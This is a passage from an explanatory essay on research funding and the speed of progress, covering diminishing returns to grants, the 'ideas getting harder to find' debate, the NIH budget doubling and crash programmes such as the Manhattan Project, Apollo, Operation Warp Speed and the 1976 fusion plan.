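Someone who saw only the grants and total output would find diminishing returns. Going from one grant to two adds 8 units, while going from two to four adds 7 per grant. They might therefore move a grant from C to A, expecting a net gain of about 1 unit. In fact, C would lose 6 units and A would gain only 2.

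Following the same people as their funding changes can reduce this problem. Fortin and Currie did this and found that researchers whose grants grew in the following four years did not, on average, increase their output. This is better evidence of low marginal returns than the comparison between researchers, but it isn't conclusive. If reviewers gave larger grants to people who had just had unusually good years, a later return to normal could hide the benefit of the money. The benefits could also take longer than four years to appear.

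NIH's *Request for Information* (June 2026) proposed limiting each principal investigator to two, three or four research project grants at a time, partly because of studies showing diminishing returns. A limit of four would free $1.28 billion for about 1,900 grants to other investigators, and a limit of two would free $3.53 billion for about 5,230. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that the studies show correlations rather than causes and measure output by papers and citations. It proposes an experiment in which NIH would randomly assign applications to two tracks, one favouring people with no more than one grant.

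Even a reliable estimate of b for individual grants would not be an estimate of λ for a field, because a funder who doubles a field's budget can double the number of laboratories instead of the size of each one. This avoids overloading laboratory leaders, but the new laboratories may repeat existing work, and they may be less productive if reviewers had good reason to reject them before.

### Crowded fields

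More laboratories also produce more papers, and researchers can read only so many. To test whether this makes it harder for new ideas to gain attention, Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As fields grew, the same papers tended to remain the most cited, and new papers became less likely to join them.

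Chu and Evans measured turnover by correlating the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with the ranking in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. In their supplementary analysis, a tenfold increase in the number of papers published per year was associated with a correlation 0.09 higher, about the same change as for a field aging 15 years. If the relationship holds for smaller changes, doubling the number of papers would correspond to an increase of only about 0.03.

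Individual authors also changed their citation habits. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field in the data, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers when the field was ten times as large. Because this compares authors with themselves, new researchers with different habits can't fully explain the change.

Chu and Evans suggest that researchers in crowded fields judge new papers by how they relate to familiar work, because they lack the time to assess each one separately. If so, crowded fields have a coordination problem on a larger scale than the communication overhead within a team. Good ideas can go unused because the researchers who could use them never notice them.

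The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Fields usually get larger as they get older, and Chu and Evans admit that they can't fully separate the two. Ageing could slow turnover because important discoveries become harder to make, even if researchers recognised every good paper immediately. Some of the effect may also be statistical. If two papers normally attract 100 and 110 citations a year, random variation can easily reverse their order. With 1,000 and 1,100 citations, a reversal is much less likely, so rankings in a larger field may be more stable even if its ideas change just as fast.

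A field can keep making progress even if its list of highly cited papers stays the same. Researchers may keep citing an old paper because the method it introduced still works and they are using it to discover new things.

### Work that needs a large project

Some research is impossible on a small budget. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the examples of large telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and comprehensive databases. If an instrument costs $1 billion, half that amount buys no observations. Doubling the budget from $500 million to $1 billion therefore more than doubles the output, although a second identical instrument might add much less than the first.

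Comparisons of ordinary grants reveal little about very large projects. NSERC grants were small, and Fortin and Currie accept that some large projects, such as the Human Genome Project, had a real impact. Large teams also make many of the most important discoveries. Huang and Xie found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same decades and broad areas of science. That doesn't show that the extra authors caused the success, but it makes it hard to believe that large teams produce only minor improvements.

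Small teams can use some expensive instruments. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* argues that access to observing time lets small teams develop new ideas. A funder can therefore pay for a shared telescope and still let many small groups choose their own questions.

The best team size can also change as a project advances. The Good Science Project gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it, and Howard Florey and others spent years testing it in patients and learning to manufacture it. Those additional people would have had no drug to test before Fleming's discovery.

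## How much more effort does steady progress take as a field advances?

To measure how much harder progress becomes, economists follow one field for decades and work out how much effort it needs to keep improving at the same rate. Comparing laboratories at one moment reveals little about this, because they all work at roughly the same stage of their field. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones also developed the model that has appeared throughout. The detailed figures below come from the paper's 2017 working version.

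### Measuring effort and output

Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort that produces it. If 10 researchers once raised a crop's yield by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 40, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree. A laboratory that spends $100 million when a graduate earns $100,000 counts as 1,000 "effective researchers", even if it spends much of that on equipment. Without this step, rising wages would look like rising effort. The method also gives less weight to less able researchers if laboratories pay them less.

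The measure of output varies by field. For chips it is the number of transistors on a processor, and for crops it is the yield per acre. For the whole economy it is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life that falling mortality saves. They couldn't easily find research spending by disease, so they measured effort by counting medical publications, which studies of grants usually treat as an output.

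| Field and period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | Change per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −5.3% | 13 years |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | −6.2% | 11 years |
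| New drug approvals, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | −3.5% | 20 years |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | −0.6% | 116 years |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | −3.7% | 19 years |
| Sales of 469 US firms, three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | −11.1% | 6 years |

Research productivity nearly always falls, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what counts as research. Counting work on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds cuts the rise in corn research from 23-fold to about 5-fold. For cotton, the same change turns a fall in research productivity into a rise of 1.3% a year. For cancer, research productivity falls 1.2-fold when all publications are counted and 4.8-fold when only those on clinical trials are.

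Progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each clinical trial publication corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 it corresponded to just over one year.

The evidence from firms is broader but less precise, because sales can grow for many reasons besides research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues included those firms and treated any growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the 469 firms in the main sample.

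### What the chip industry's growth implies

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over those 43 years. That is (ln 18)/43, or 6.7% a year, so effort doubled about every ten years.

These two growth rates are enough to calculate the return to research, λ/β. Dividing the Jones model by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

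g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

For g_A to stay constant, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. If effort grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λg_R, while A^β grows at βg_A. Setting these equal gives:

λ/β = g_A / g_R

Chip density grew 35% a year and research effort 6.7%, so λ/β is about 5, and each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. For the US economy, total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 1.5% a year and effort 4.3%, so λ/β is about 0.35. Effort took 16 years to double, and TFP rose about 27% in that time.

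The rule holds exactly only when growth is steady, and US productivity growth slowed. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by assuming λ is 1, so research productivity falls at the rate βg_A. Dividing its annual fall of about 5% by TFP growth of 1.5% gives a β of more than 3, or a λ/β of about 0.3. The same method applied to their crop figures gives λ/β values between 0.14 and 0.40, except for the one cotton measure on which research productivity rose.

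Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the lowest β, because chip technology advanced so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips, which nearly every industry can use, made it worthwhile to increase research effort despite the falling productivity. A short halving time can therefore result from fast progress, even if each step is not unusually hard.

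### Why growth rates do not reveal λ

A funder considering doubling a programme's budget needs to know λ, but the growth rates give only its ratio to β. The chip data imply a β of 0.19 if λ is 1, and 0.05 if λ is 0.25. The same 43-year record could therefore have come from a field with heavy duplication where difficulty rises slowly, or from one with no duplication where difficulty rises faster.

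The possibilities differ greatly when effort changes suddenly. The table assumes that a chip industry on its historical path doubles its effort overnight, then keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been.

| λ | β | Growth of density just after the doubling | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 69% a year | 5.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 49% a year | 3.3 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 41% a year | 1.7 years |

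In all three cases the lead eventually approaches about ten years, which is how long effort takes to double. But a funder who wants a result within a decade would gain more than three times as much with a λ of 1 as with a λ of 0.25.

The same uncertainty affects guesses about what would have happened with less money. Density doubled about 21 times by 2014. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, it would have doubled about 10 times with a λ of 1, and about 16 times with a λ of 0.25.

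Estimating λ separately would require a case in which effort departed sharply from its trend for reasons outside the field, because money that arrives just after a breakthrough will appear to have caused the progress that follows. Most work on growth assumes a value instead. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main results and check them at 3/4, noting that economists haven't agreed on a value. At 3/4, the 18-fold rise in chip research would count as about a 9-fold rise in effort after adjusting for duplication, so the fall in research productivity would be smaller but still large.

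They also give a reason to expect λ to be lower for a sudden increase in research than for a gradual one. Doubling a field's research within a year could cause a lot of duplication and bring in weaker researchers, while the same increase over decades might cause much less of either problem. A value of λ that fits half a century of chip research could therefore be too high for a crash programme.

The assumed value of λ matters a lot in forecasts of very fast progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring a century of technological development in less than a decade. They estimate that global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. Making research ten times as fast would take 10 times the effort if λ is 1, about 22 times if it is 0.75, and 100 times if it is 0.5, before allowing for any rise in difficulty.

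### Percentages or absolute gains?

DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asked why proportional growth should be the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, made the same objection in much more detail. They calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, 18 times as many researchers were producing 1.16 million times as many ideas, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Productivity fell 18-fold only if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors.

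Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They suggest in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title in some ways. They defend that narrower claim in their reply to Guzey and colleagues. They care about exponential growth because living standards in countries such as the United States have grown that way for more than a century.

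For chips, both calculations are right. With a β of 0.19, the model implies that each researcher adds more transistors every year but a smaller percentage. For corn, Guzey and colleagues point out that yields grew by a similar number of bushels each year, while effort rose at least fivefold. Each researcher must therefore have added fewer bushels over time, so research productivity fell by either measure. Guzey and colleagues say US TFP has also grown roughly linearly since 1950, and research effort in the economy rose over that period too.

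Guzey and colleagues' criticism of the medical results is harder to answer. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips and crops but in years of life saved for diseases, because life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to match past progress makes output look steady by construction, so any growth in the number of researchers will appear as falling productivity. They also expect each additional year of life to require more discoveries than the last, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. When they allow for this, research productivity rises 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

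The choice of unit matters less to someone deciding how much to spend on a fixed goal. Suppose we measure a chip by the square root of its transistor count. The growth rate halves, so β doubles and λ/β falls from about 5 to 2.6. But λ stays the same, and so does the predicted effect of extra effort on the date when chips reach a given density. The choice of unit does make λ/β alone a poor way to rank fields, since doubling the transistors on a chip and doubling the productivity of an economy are very different achievements.

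### Who counts as a chip researcher?

Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the 18-fold figure for chips is fragile. They first leave out research unrelated to semiconductors, which had grown to make up most of Intel's research. Bloom and colleagues had already made this adjustment as a check, and it reduces the rise in effort to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work went into products such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. Next, they assume that the typical semiconductor researcher had become only a quarter as productive because the most gifted people moved into software, which removes the rise altogether. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies made every idea twice as hard to produce and put into use, which would mean that the ideas themselves have become twice as easy to find.

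They present this as a hypothetical, and they too find it implausible that effort stayed constant. Only the first step rests on data about the companies' research. The assumption about talent relies on studies of mathematically gifted young people, which found that the highest scorers were several times more likely than those just below them to obtain a patent or a doctorate. These studies are weak evidence about how the average ability of an industry's staff changed over four decades. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

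The return to research on chips is uncertain because it depends on how much research effort is estimated to have risen. If effort rose 8-fold, λ/β would be about 7, and if it rose 4-fold, about 11. The broadest measure that Bloom and colleagues tried, a 26-fold rise, gives 4.6. All of these values are far above the figure for the economy, but they vary too much to give a precise value for chips.

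If the companies did become slower and more bureaucratic, that would be a failure of organisation that a better-run programme could avoid. The Jones model would count this failure as part of β, because it grew worse over the same years in which the technology advanced. The measured fall in research productivity is therefore an upper limit on how much harder the science itself became, but only if nothing else, such as better tools from other industries, made research easier at the same time.

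### Less able researchers

A field that expands quickly may have to hire less able researchers. Dividing spending by wages corrects for this only if pay is proportional to ability. Suppose a field doubles its staff with people who are half as productive as the existing ones but earn 80% as much. Headcount rises by 100%, spending by 80% and output by only 50%. Measuring effort by spending would show research productivity falling by a sixth, even though ideas had not become harder to find.

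Guzey and colleagues argue that research pay varies far less than ability. They give the example of Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers. In 1976 he earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only about 22% more than the average male graduate. If he was many times as productive as an ordinary engineer, the spending measure greatly understated his contribution.

We can't infer how average ability changed from one famous engineer, and a larger field may also attract gifted people who would otherwise have worked in other fields. For a funder, the speed of expansion probably matters more than the final size. Doubling a field in a year means recruiting people who are already qualified. Over 15 years, a funder can pay to train new people, including some who would be better than the current staff.

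### The burden of knowledge

Researchers may need more time to train as a field advances. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found in 2009 that inventors were getting older when they first obtained a patent and that research teams were getting larger. Jones's explanation is that people must learn more and more before they can add anything new.

Taking longer to reach the frontier reduces the amount of research each person does. A scientist who reaches it at 25 and retires at 65 has 40 productive years, and one who reaches it at 30 has 35. The field then needs 14% more scientists to get the same number of years of research. If people specialise more narrowly to shorten their training, they need more colleagues to cover everything a project requires, and larger teams lose more time to communication.

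This burden depends on how much knowledge a field has accumulated, so it is part of β in the Jones model. It also affects how quickly money can help. In a young field, a good graduate may be useful within months, but in a mature one, the extra researchers a funder pays for today may still be in training several years later. Better textbooks, better teaching, or a new theory that replaces many separate results could shorten that training.

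### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

The figures for the whole economy depend on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, even though income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia add almost nothing to measured output, and can reduce it if they replace products people used to buy.

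These examples are good evidence that TFP can miss a lot of progress over a decade or in a single country, but they don't easily explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. For mismeasurement to account for the whole fall, true productivity growth in the 2000s would have to be 41 times the measured rate. Even if the measured rate were only 1% a year, the true rate would be 41%.

A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), separates the production of ideas from their effect on growth by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research input increased, and the percentage rise in patents that accompanied a given rise in research inputs stayed flat or grew. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady.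 But the part of growth that patents do not account for declined.

If Fort and colleagues are right, hiring more researchers may do less for the economy than the usual reading of Bloom and colleagues implies. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that enough additional researchers, human or artificial, would restore fast growth if the obstacle is that each researcher contributes less than before, but not if it lies elsewhere. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

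Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. If firms now patent smaller improvements than they used to, patents per researcher could rise even as useful ideas per researcher fall. The steady link between patents and productivity growth is some evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. The study also has little bearing on the chip results, because the number of transistors on a processor doesn't depend on how well a company sells it.

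In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Bloom himself said it was fairly obvious that individual areas slow down, and that the question was whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. For national growth, progress in one industry can replace progress in another. A funder who wants a particular result has fewer substitutes, but may still have some. For example, someone who measured progress in computing by improvements in vacuum tubes would have seen a slowdown and missed the transistor, which did the same job.

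## What happened when governments tried to speed research up with money?

Governments sometimes raise research spending sharply because of a war, an arms race or a political bargain, rather than because a field is close to a breakthrough. These episodes help show what money does, because the extra spending is not just a response to progress already under way. Economists have used them to measure how spending affects scientists' pay, publications and patents. There is less evidence on how much sooner results arrive, and it comes mostly from industrial firms and a few crash programmes (projects given far more money than usual in order to finish sooner).

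### Scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and a country can't train many more physicists within a year. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examines whether federal research spending therefore raises the pay of existing scientists. It compares changes in spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in a large US household survey.

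According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), Goolsbee found in data from 1968 to 1994 that federal spending substantially raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in both groups, so the difference suggests that federal spending caused the increase.

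During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy, according to the economist Paul Romer. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised wages by 6.2% for physicists and 5% for aeronautical engineers. If a laboratory spent its whole budget on physicists, 11% more money would buy only 4.5% more of their time.

Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, so the true effect would be about two thirds to three quarters of the estimate. He writes in his summary that "a significant fraction" of the money went into higher salaries. Forbes ASAP goes further and claims that most of it did.

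Laboratories can also spend new money on things other than people, but Romer notes that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of university research spending in the 1990s. He expects higher pay to increase the supply of scientists only slightly, partly because students know little about future wages when they choose a subject.

Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no federal money, and Goolsbee argues that government spending therefore crowds out private research. But Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when a government financed 10% more research in an industry or firm, private research spending there rose by 5% to 6%. Research employment rose too, so higher wages don't explain the whole increase.

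Both findings could be correct. An industry that receives government money can hire people away from other industries, so it grows even if the total number of researchers barely changes. Comparisons between industries would also miss a rise in pay that affected all of them. For a funder who wants a particular result, it doesn't matter that the new researchers came from other industries. A small field that can hire from neighbouring fields will probably lose less of its money to higher pay than Goolsbee's national figures suggest.

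### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, after a bipartisan group in Congress pressed for an increase. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the budget grew 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, but 66% after adjusting for biomedical research costs. Research costs therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices.

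The government then nearly froze the budget. By 2007, real spending had fallen 10.9% from its peak, measured with the research index. Freeman and Van Reenen write that this undid much of the doubling, but their own figures suggest it undid about a quarter, since a 66% rise followed by a 10.9% fall leaves spending 48% above its starting point.

Researchers applying for grants were nevertheless worse off than before the doubling. The table combines Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for new and experienced applicants for R01 and equivalent grants.

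| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Share of applications that succeeded | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The number of NIH awards rose by only 19% during the doubling, then fell below its 1998 level even though the real budget was still about 50% higher than in 1998. NIH had made its grants larger, and because each grant lasts several years, it had already committed part of its later budgets to grants awarded in 2003. As their chances of winning a grant fell, researchers submitted more proposals, which left them less time for research. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that by 2007 successful applicants were writing about two proposals for each award.

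It is hard to find any effect of the doubling on scientific output. The number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept rising steadily after 1999 but did not clearly accelerate. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of US scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget grew. Freeman and Van Reenen admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that the papers may have improved in quality. Ten years is a short time in medicine, where a new laboratory may need several years to produce its first important result.

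They put part of the problem down to speed. In their model, the number of researchers in a year equals the newcomers plus those who stayed from the year before:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_(t−1)

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 researchers in five years, it must take on 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. In the sixth year, when it has stopped growing and only replaces those who leave, it needs 75. More than half of the places for newcomers disappear without any budget cut. If the field had expanded over 15 years instead, the number of places would have fallen only from 107 to 75.

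Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of expansion, because opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the rate, the five-year expansion causes three times as much in total as the 15-year one. But the faster expansion supplies researchers earlier, and by the end of the fifteenth year it has provided 6,500 extra researcher-years, compared with 4,000 for the 15-year one. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth because they want a larger research system that lasts. Someone who needs a result by a certain date may reasonably accept the disruption.

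Much of the disruption at NIH affected postdocs, researchers who have a doctorate but work in someone else's laboratory. Their numbers grew rapidly while the number of principal investigators hardly changed, and when the money stopped growing, postdocs competed for very few permanent posts.

Some people leave research when funding stops, and later money may not bring them back. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payments to tax records for staff in laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant, and compared how careers changed in laboratories with and without a funding interruption. An interruption of more than 30 days made staff 3 percentage points (40%) more likely to be no longer working in the United States. When a sudden funding increase ends in a freeze, research can therefore lose some of the people the increase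 paid to train.

### Near the funding line

The doubling was a single event with nothing to compare it to, but grant decisions offer thousands of comparisons. Reviewers score each application, and NIH funds them roughly in order of score until the money runs out, so a scientist who just misses the cutoff is probably about as able as one who just clears it. If their later output differs, the grant is the most likely cause.

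*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used this method on all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. It found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase. This implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small because researchers who narrowly miss an NIH grant can often get money from other funders. The study therefore measures the effect of getting a grant from NIH, not of having money at all, so the $1.7 million figure isn't what NIH pays for a paper. Doubling the budget of a whole field could do more, since it would add to the total instead of replacing one funder's money with another's. A similar comparison in Chile found that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

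*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied whole areas of research by using a quirk in how NIH distributes money. Committees of scientists score applications within one scientific subject, but each NIH institute, which usually covers a group of diseases, has its own budget and funding line. Whether an area does well near that line is partly luck. If ten applications on the genetics of cancer fall just above or below it, one would expect the institute to fund about five. If it funds seven, the area gets two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with its scientific promise.

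An extra $10 million for a research area led to an estimated 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. Half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so studies that follow money only within one disease would miss about half of the effect. The estimate allows for the possibility that public research replaces private research.

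The windfall method gives good evidence that more money causes more patents, which is more encouraging than the result for individual scientists. But patents vary enormously in value, and the finding about other diseases is discouraging for a funder who wants one specific cure. The method also relies on small changes in funding near the cutoff, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a programme multiplies its budget by ten.

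### What firms pay to finish sooner

Companies often have a target date for finishing a product. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues (1971), in *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation*, asked managers how the cost of about 30 innovations would have changed if their firms had finished them sooner or later. The answers varied widely between projects, but these and later estimates suggest that finishing 1% sooner typically costs roughly 1% to 2% more.

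We can convert these figures into λ, because in the Jones model m times the effort multiplies the time to a goal by m^(−λ) and the total cost by m^(1−λ). If ε is the percentage rise in cost for finishing 1% sooner, combining the two gives:

λ = 1/(1 + ε)

An ε of 1 corresponds to a λ of 0.5, and an ε of 2 to a λ of about 0.33. If the same relationship held for large changes, finishing in half the time would take four to eight times the effort at any moment and cost two to four times as much in total.

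Managers were guessing about projects they never ran, and they were mostly developing products that their firms already knew how to make. Some steps also have to be done in order, which makes it harder to use money to shorten a schedule by a lot than by a little. The managers' estimates are probably optimistic for research that depends on a discovery.

Frederic Scherer, an economist who had studied weapons projects, gave three reasons why faster research costs more in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) and related work. A firm in a hurry adds more people, and each one contributes less than the one before. It also starts later stages before it has learned from earlier ones, so it has to redo some of the work. And if it doesn't know which approach will succeed, it pays for several at once.

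Suppose a project can try several approaches in parallel, each with an even chance of taking three years or six. One approach takes 4.5 years on average, and the faster of two takes 3.75. With three, the average falls to about 3.4 years, so the third approach saves only half as much time as the second did. Running all three until one succeeds cuts the average wait by 25% and costs 2.25 times as much, equivalent to a λ of 0.26. It also reduces the chance of a six-year wait from 50% to 12.5%, which may matter more than the average in a war.

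### Four crash programmes

The table compares three well-known successes with fusion power, for which the US government drew up an ambitious plan in 1976.

| Programme | Known at the start | Run in parallel | What money could not hurry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | Uranium can sustain a chain reaction, at least in theory | Several ways of making bomb material | Tests on plutonium from a working reactor | First bomb test in July 1945 |
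| Apollo, 1961–1969 | Rocketry and human spaceflight | Rocket, spacecraft and practice missions | Redesign after a fatal fire | Moon landing in July 1969 |
| Operation Warp Speed, from 2020 | The virus's genome and a good target for a vaccine | Six vaccines, along with their production | Follow-up of people in trials | Two vaccines authorised in December 2020 |
| US fusion programme, from 1976 | The basic nuclear reactions, but not how to confine the fuel well enough | Several reactor designs | Building each large machine and learning from it | No demonstration power plant |

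The three successful projects all started after their fields had made important progress. When the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than three years, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated in 1940 that a small mass of uranium-235 could produce an enormous explosion. When President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in May 1961, people had already flown in space, and engineers had been working on the moon rocket's main engine since the 1950s. Vaccine researchers had already learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein to target and how to hold it in a stable shape.

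The Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, shows why a government might pay for competing approaches. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and nobody knew the best way to separate it. The project built plants for three separation processes, and also reactors to produce plutonium as an alternative. None of the separation plants worked well enough alone, so in 1945 the managers connected all three, with each plant enriching the uranium a little further.

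Apollo's managers saved time by removing serial steps. NASA, the US space agency, originally planned to add each stage of its Saturn V rocket only after the stages below it had flown successfully. In 1963 it decided to fly the complete rocket on the first attempt. This eliminated several test flights but risked losing the whole rocket to one faulty part. NASA could take this risk partly because it had tested the engines thoroughly on the ground.

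Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Firms ordinarily wait for the trial results, because they would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed. Two of the programme's six vaccines never received US authorisation, so some production was wasted, but manufacturing early let vaccination begin within days of the first approval.

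Some waiting remained in every case, despite the extra money. In spring 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, received their first plutonium from a reactor. They found that it emitted too many neutrons for the bomb they had planned, and had to reorganise the laboratory around a much harder design. Hiring more physicists in 1943 would not have revealed this, because the material did not exist yet. In the Apollo programme, a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, and the first crewed flight did not take place until more than 20 months later.

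Money can speed up some parts of a vaccine trial but not others. A trial has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Money can shorten that wait by paying for more participants, because infections accumulate faster among 30,000 people than among 3,000. It couldn't shorten the follow-up for side effects, which the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to last at least two months after the last dose for half of the participants.

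We can't tell exactly how much time the money saved. Pfizer took no US government money to develop its vaccine, yet it received authorisation a week before Moderna, which had extensive federal support. So a large company did not need direct funding for development. However, the US government had promised to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, and Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. Production was harder to speed up than the trials. The programme's goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released just over 60 million by the end of that month.

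### The 1976 fusion plan

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes plasma, an electrically charged gas, which researchers usually hold in place with magnets. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) estimated how soon different budgets could produce a working power plant.

ERDA's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) estimated that developing fusion from fiscal year 1978 to the first demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The reactor could start operating between 1993 and 2005, depending on progress and early funding. ERDA's most detailed case aimed for 1998. ERDA also considered a maximum effort that could finish around 1990, and a flat budget under which a reactor might never be built.

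That last case doesn't fit the Jones model, in which constant effort reaches any goal eventually, but it makes sense if a small budget can never pay for the large machines.

The estimate probably understated the extra cost of finishing sooner. It gave one rough total for the whole range of dates, which implies that finishing in 15 years costs about as much as finishing in 27. That is true only if λ is close to 1. With a λ of 0.5, the faster programme would cost 1.8 times as much, or $27 billion if the slower one cost $15 billion.

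The government never paid for the plan. The 1976 estimate put the cost of getting from the start of the programme to a demonstration reactor at about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. Through fiscal year 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion. In 1986 the government finished building a $372 million fusion machine in Livermore, California, and shut it down without running any experiments. By 1990 planners were aiming for a demonstration plant in 2020 or 2025, again only if budgets rose soon. Congress instead cut the fusion budget by about a third in fiscal year 1996.

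Fusion research continued to progress, but more slowly than planned. In 1997 a European machine in Britain produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, about two thirds of the power used to heat the plasma. In 2022 a US laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, though the lasers had drawn far more electricity than the reaction released. No country has operated a demonstration fusion power plant.

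Supporters of fusion often use the plan to argue that a lack of money caused the delay. The budgets show that nobody tested the faster schedules, but not that the schedules would have worked, because the dates were engineers' forecasts about machines no one had built and plasmas no one had produced. The international reactor ITER is a reason for doubt. Its partners agreed in 2006 to build it at an estimated cost of about €5 billion. The cost has since risen to around €20 billion or more, and in 2024 its managers postponed the main fusion experiments to 2039. More money in 1976 would probably have brought large machines sooner, along with some of these overruns and delays.

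### Remembering the successes

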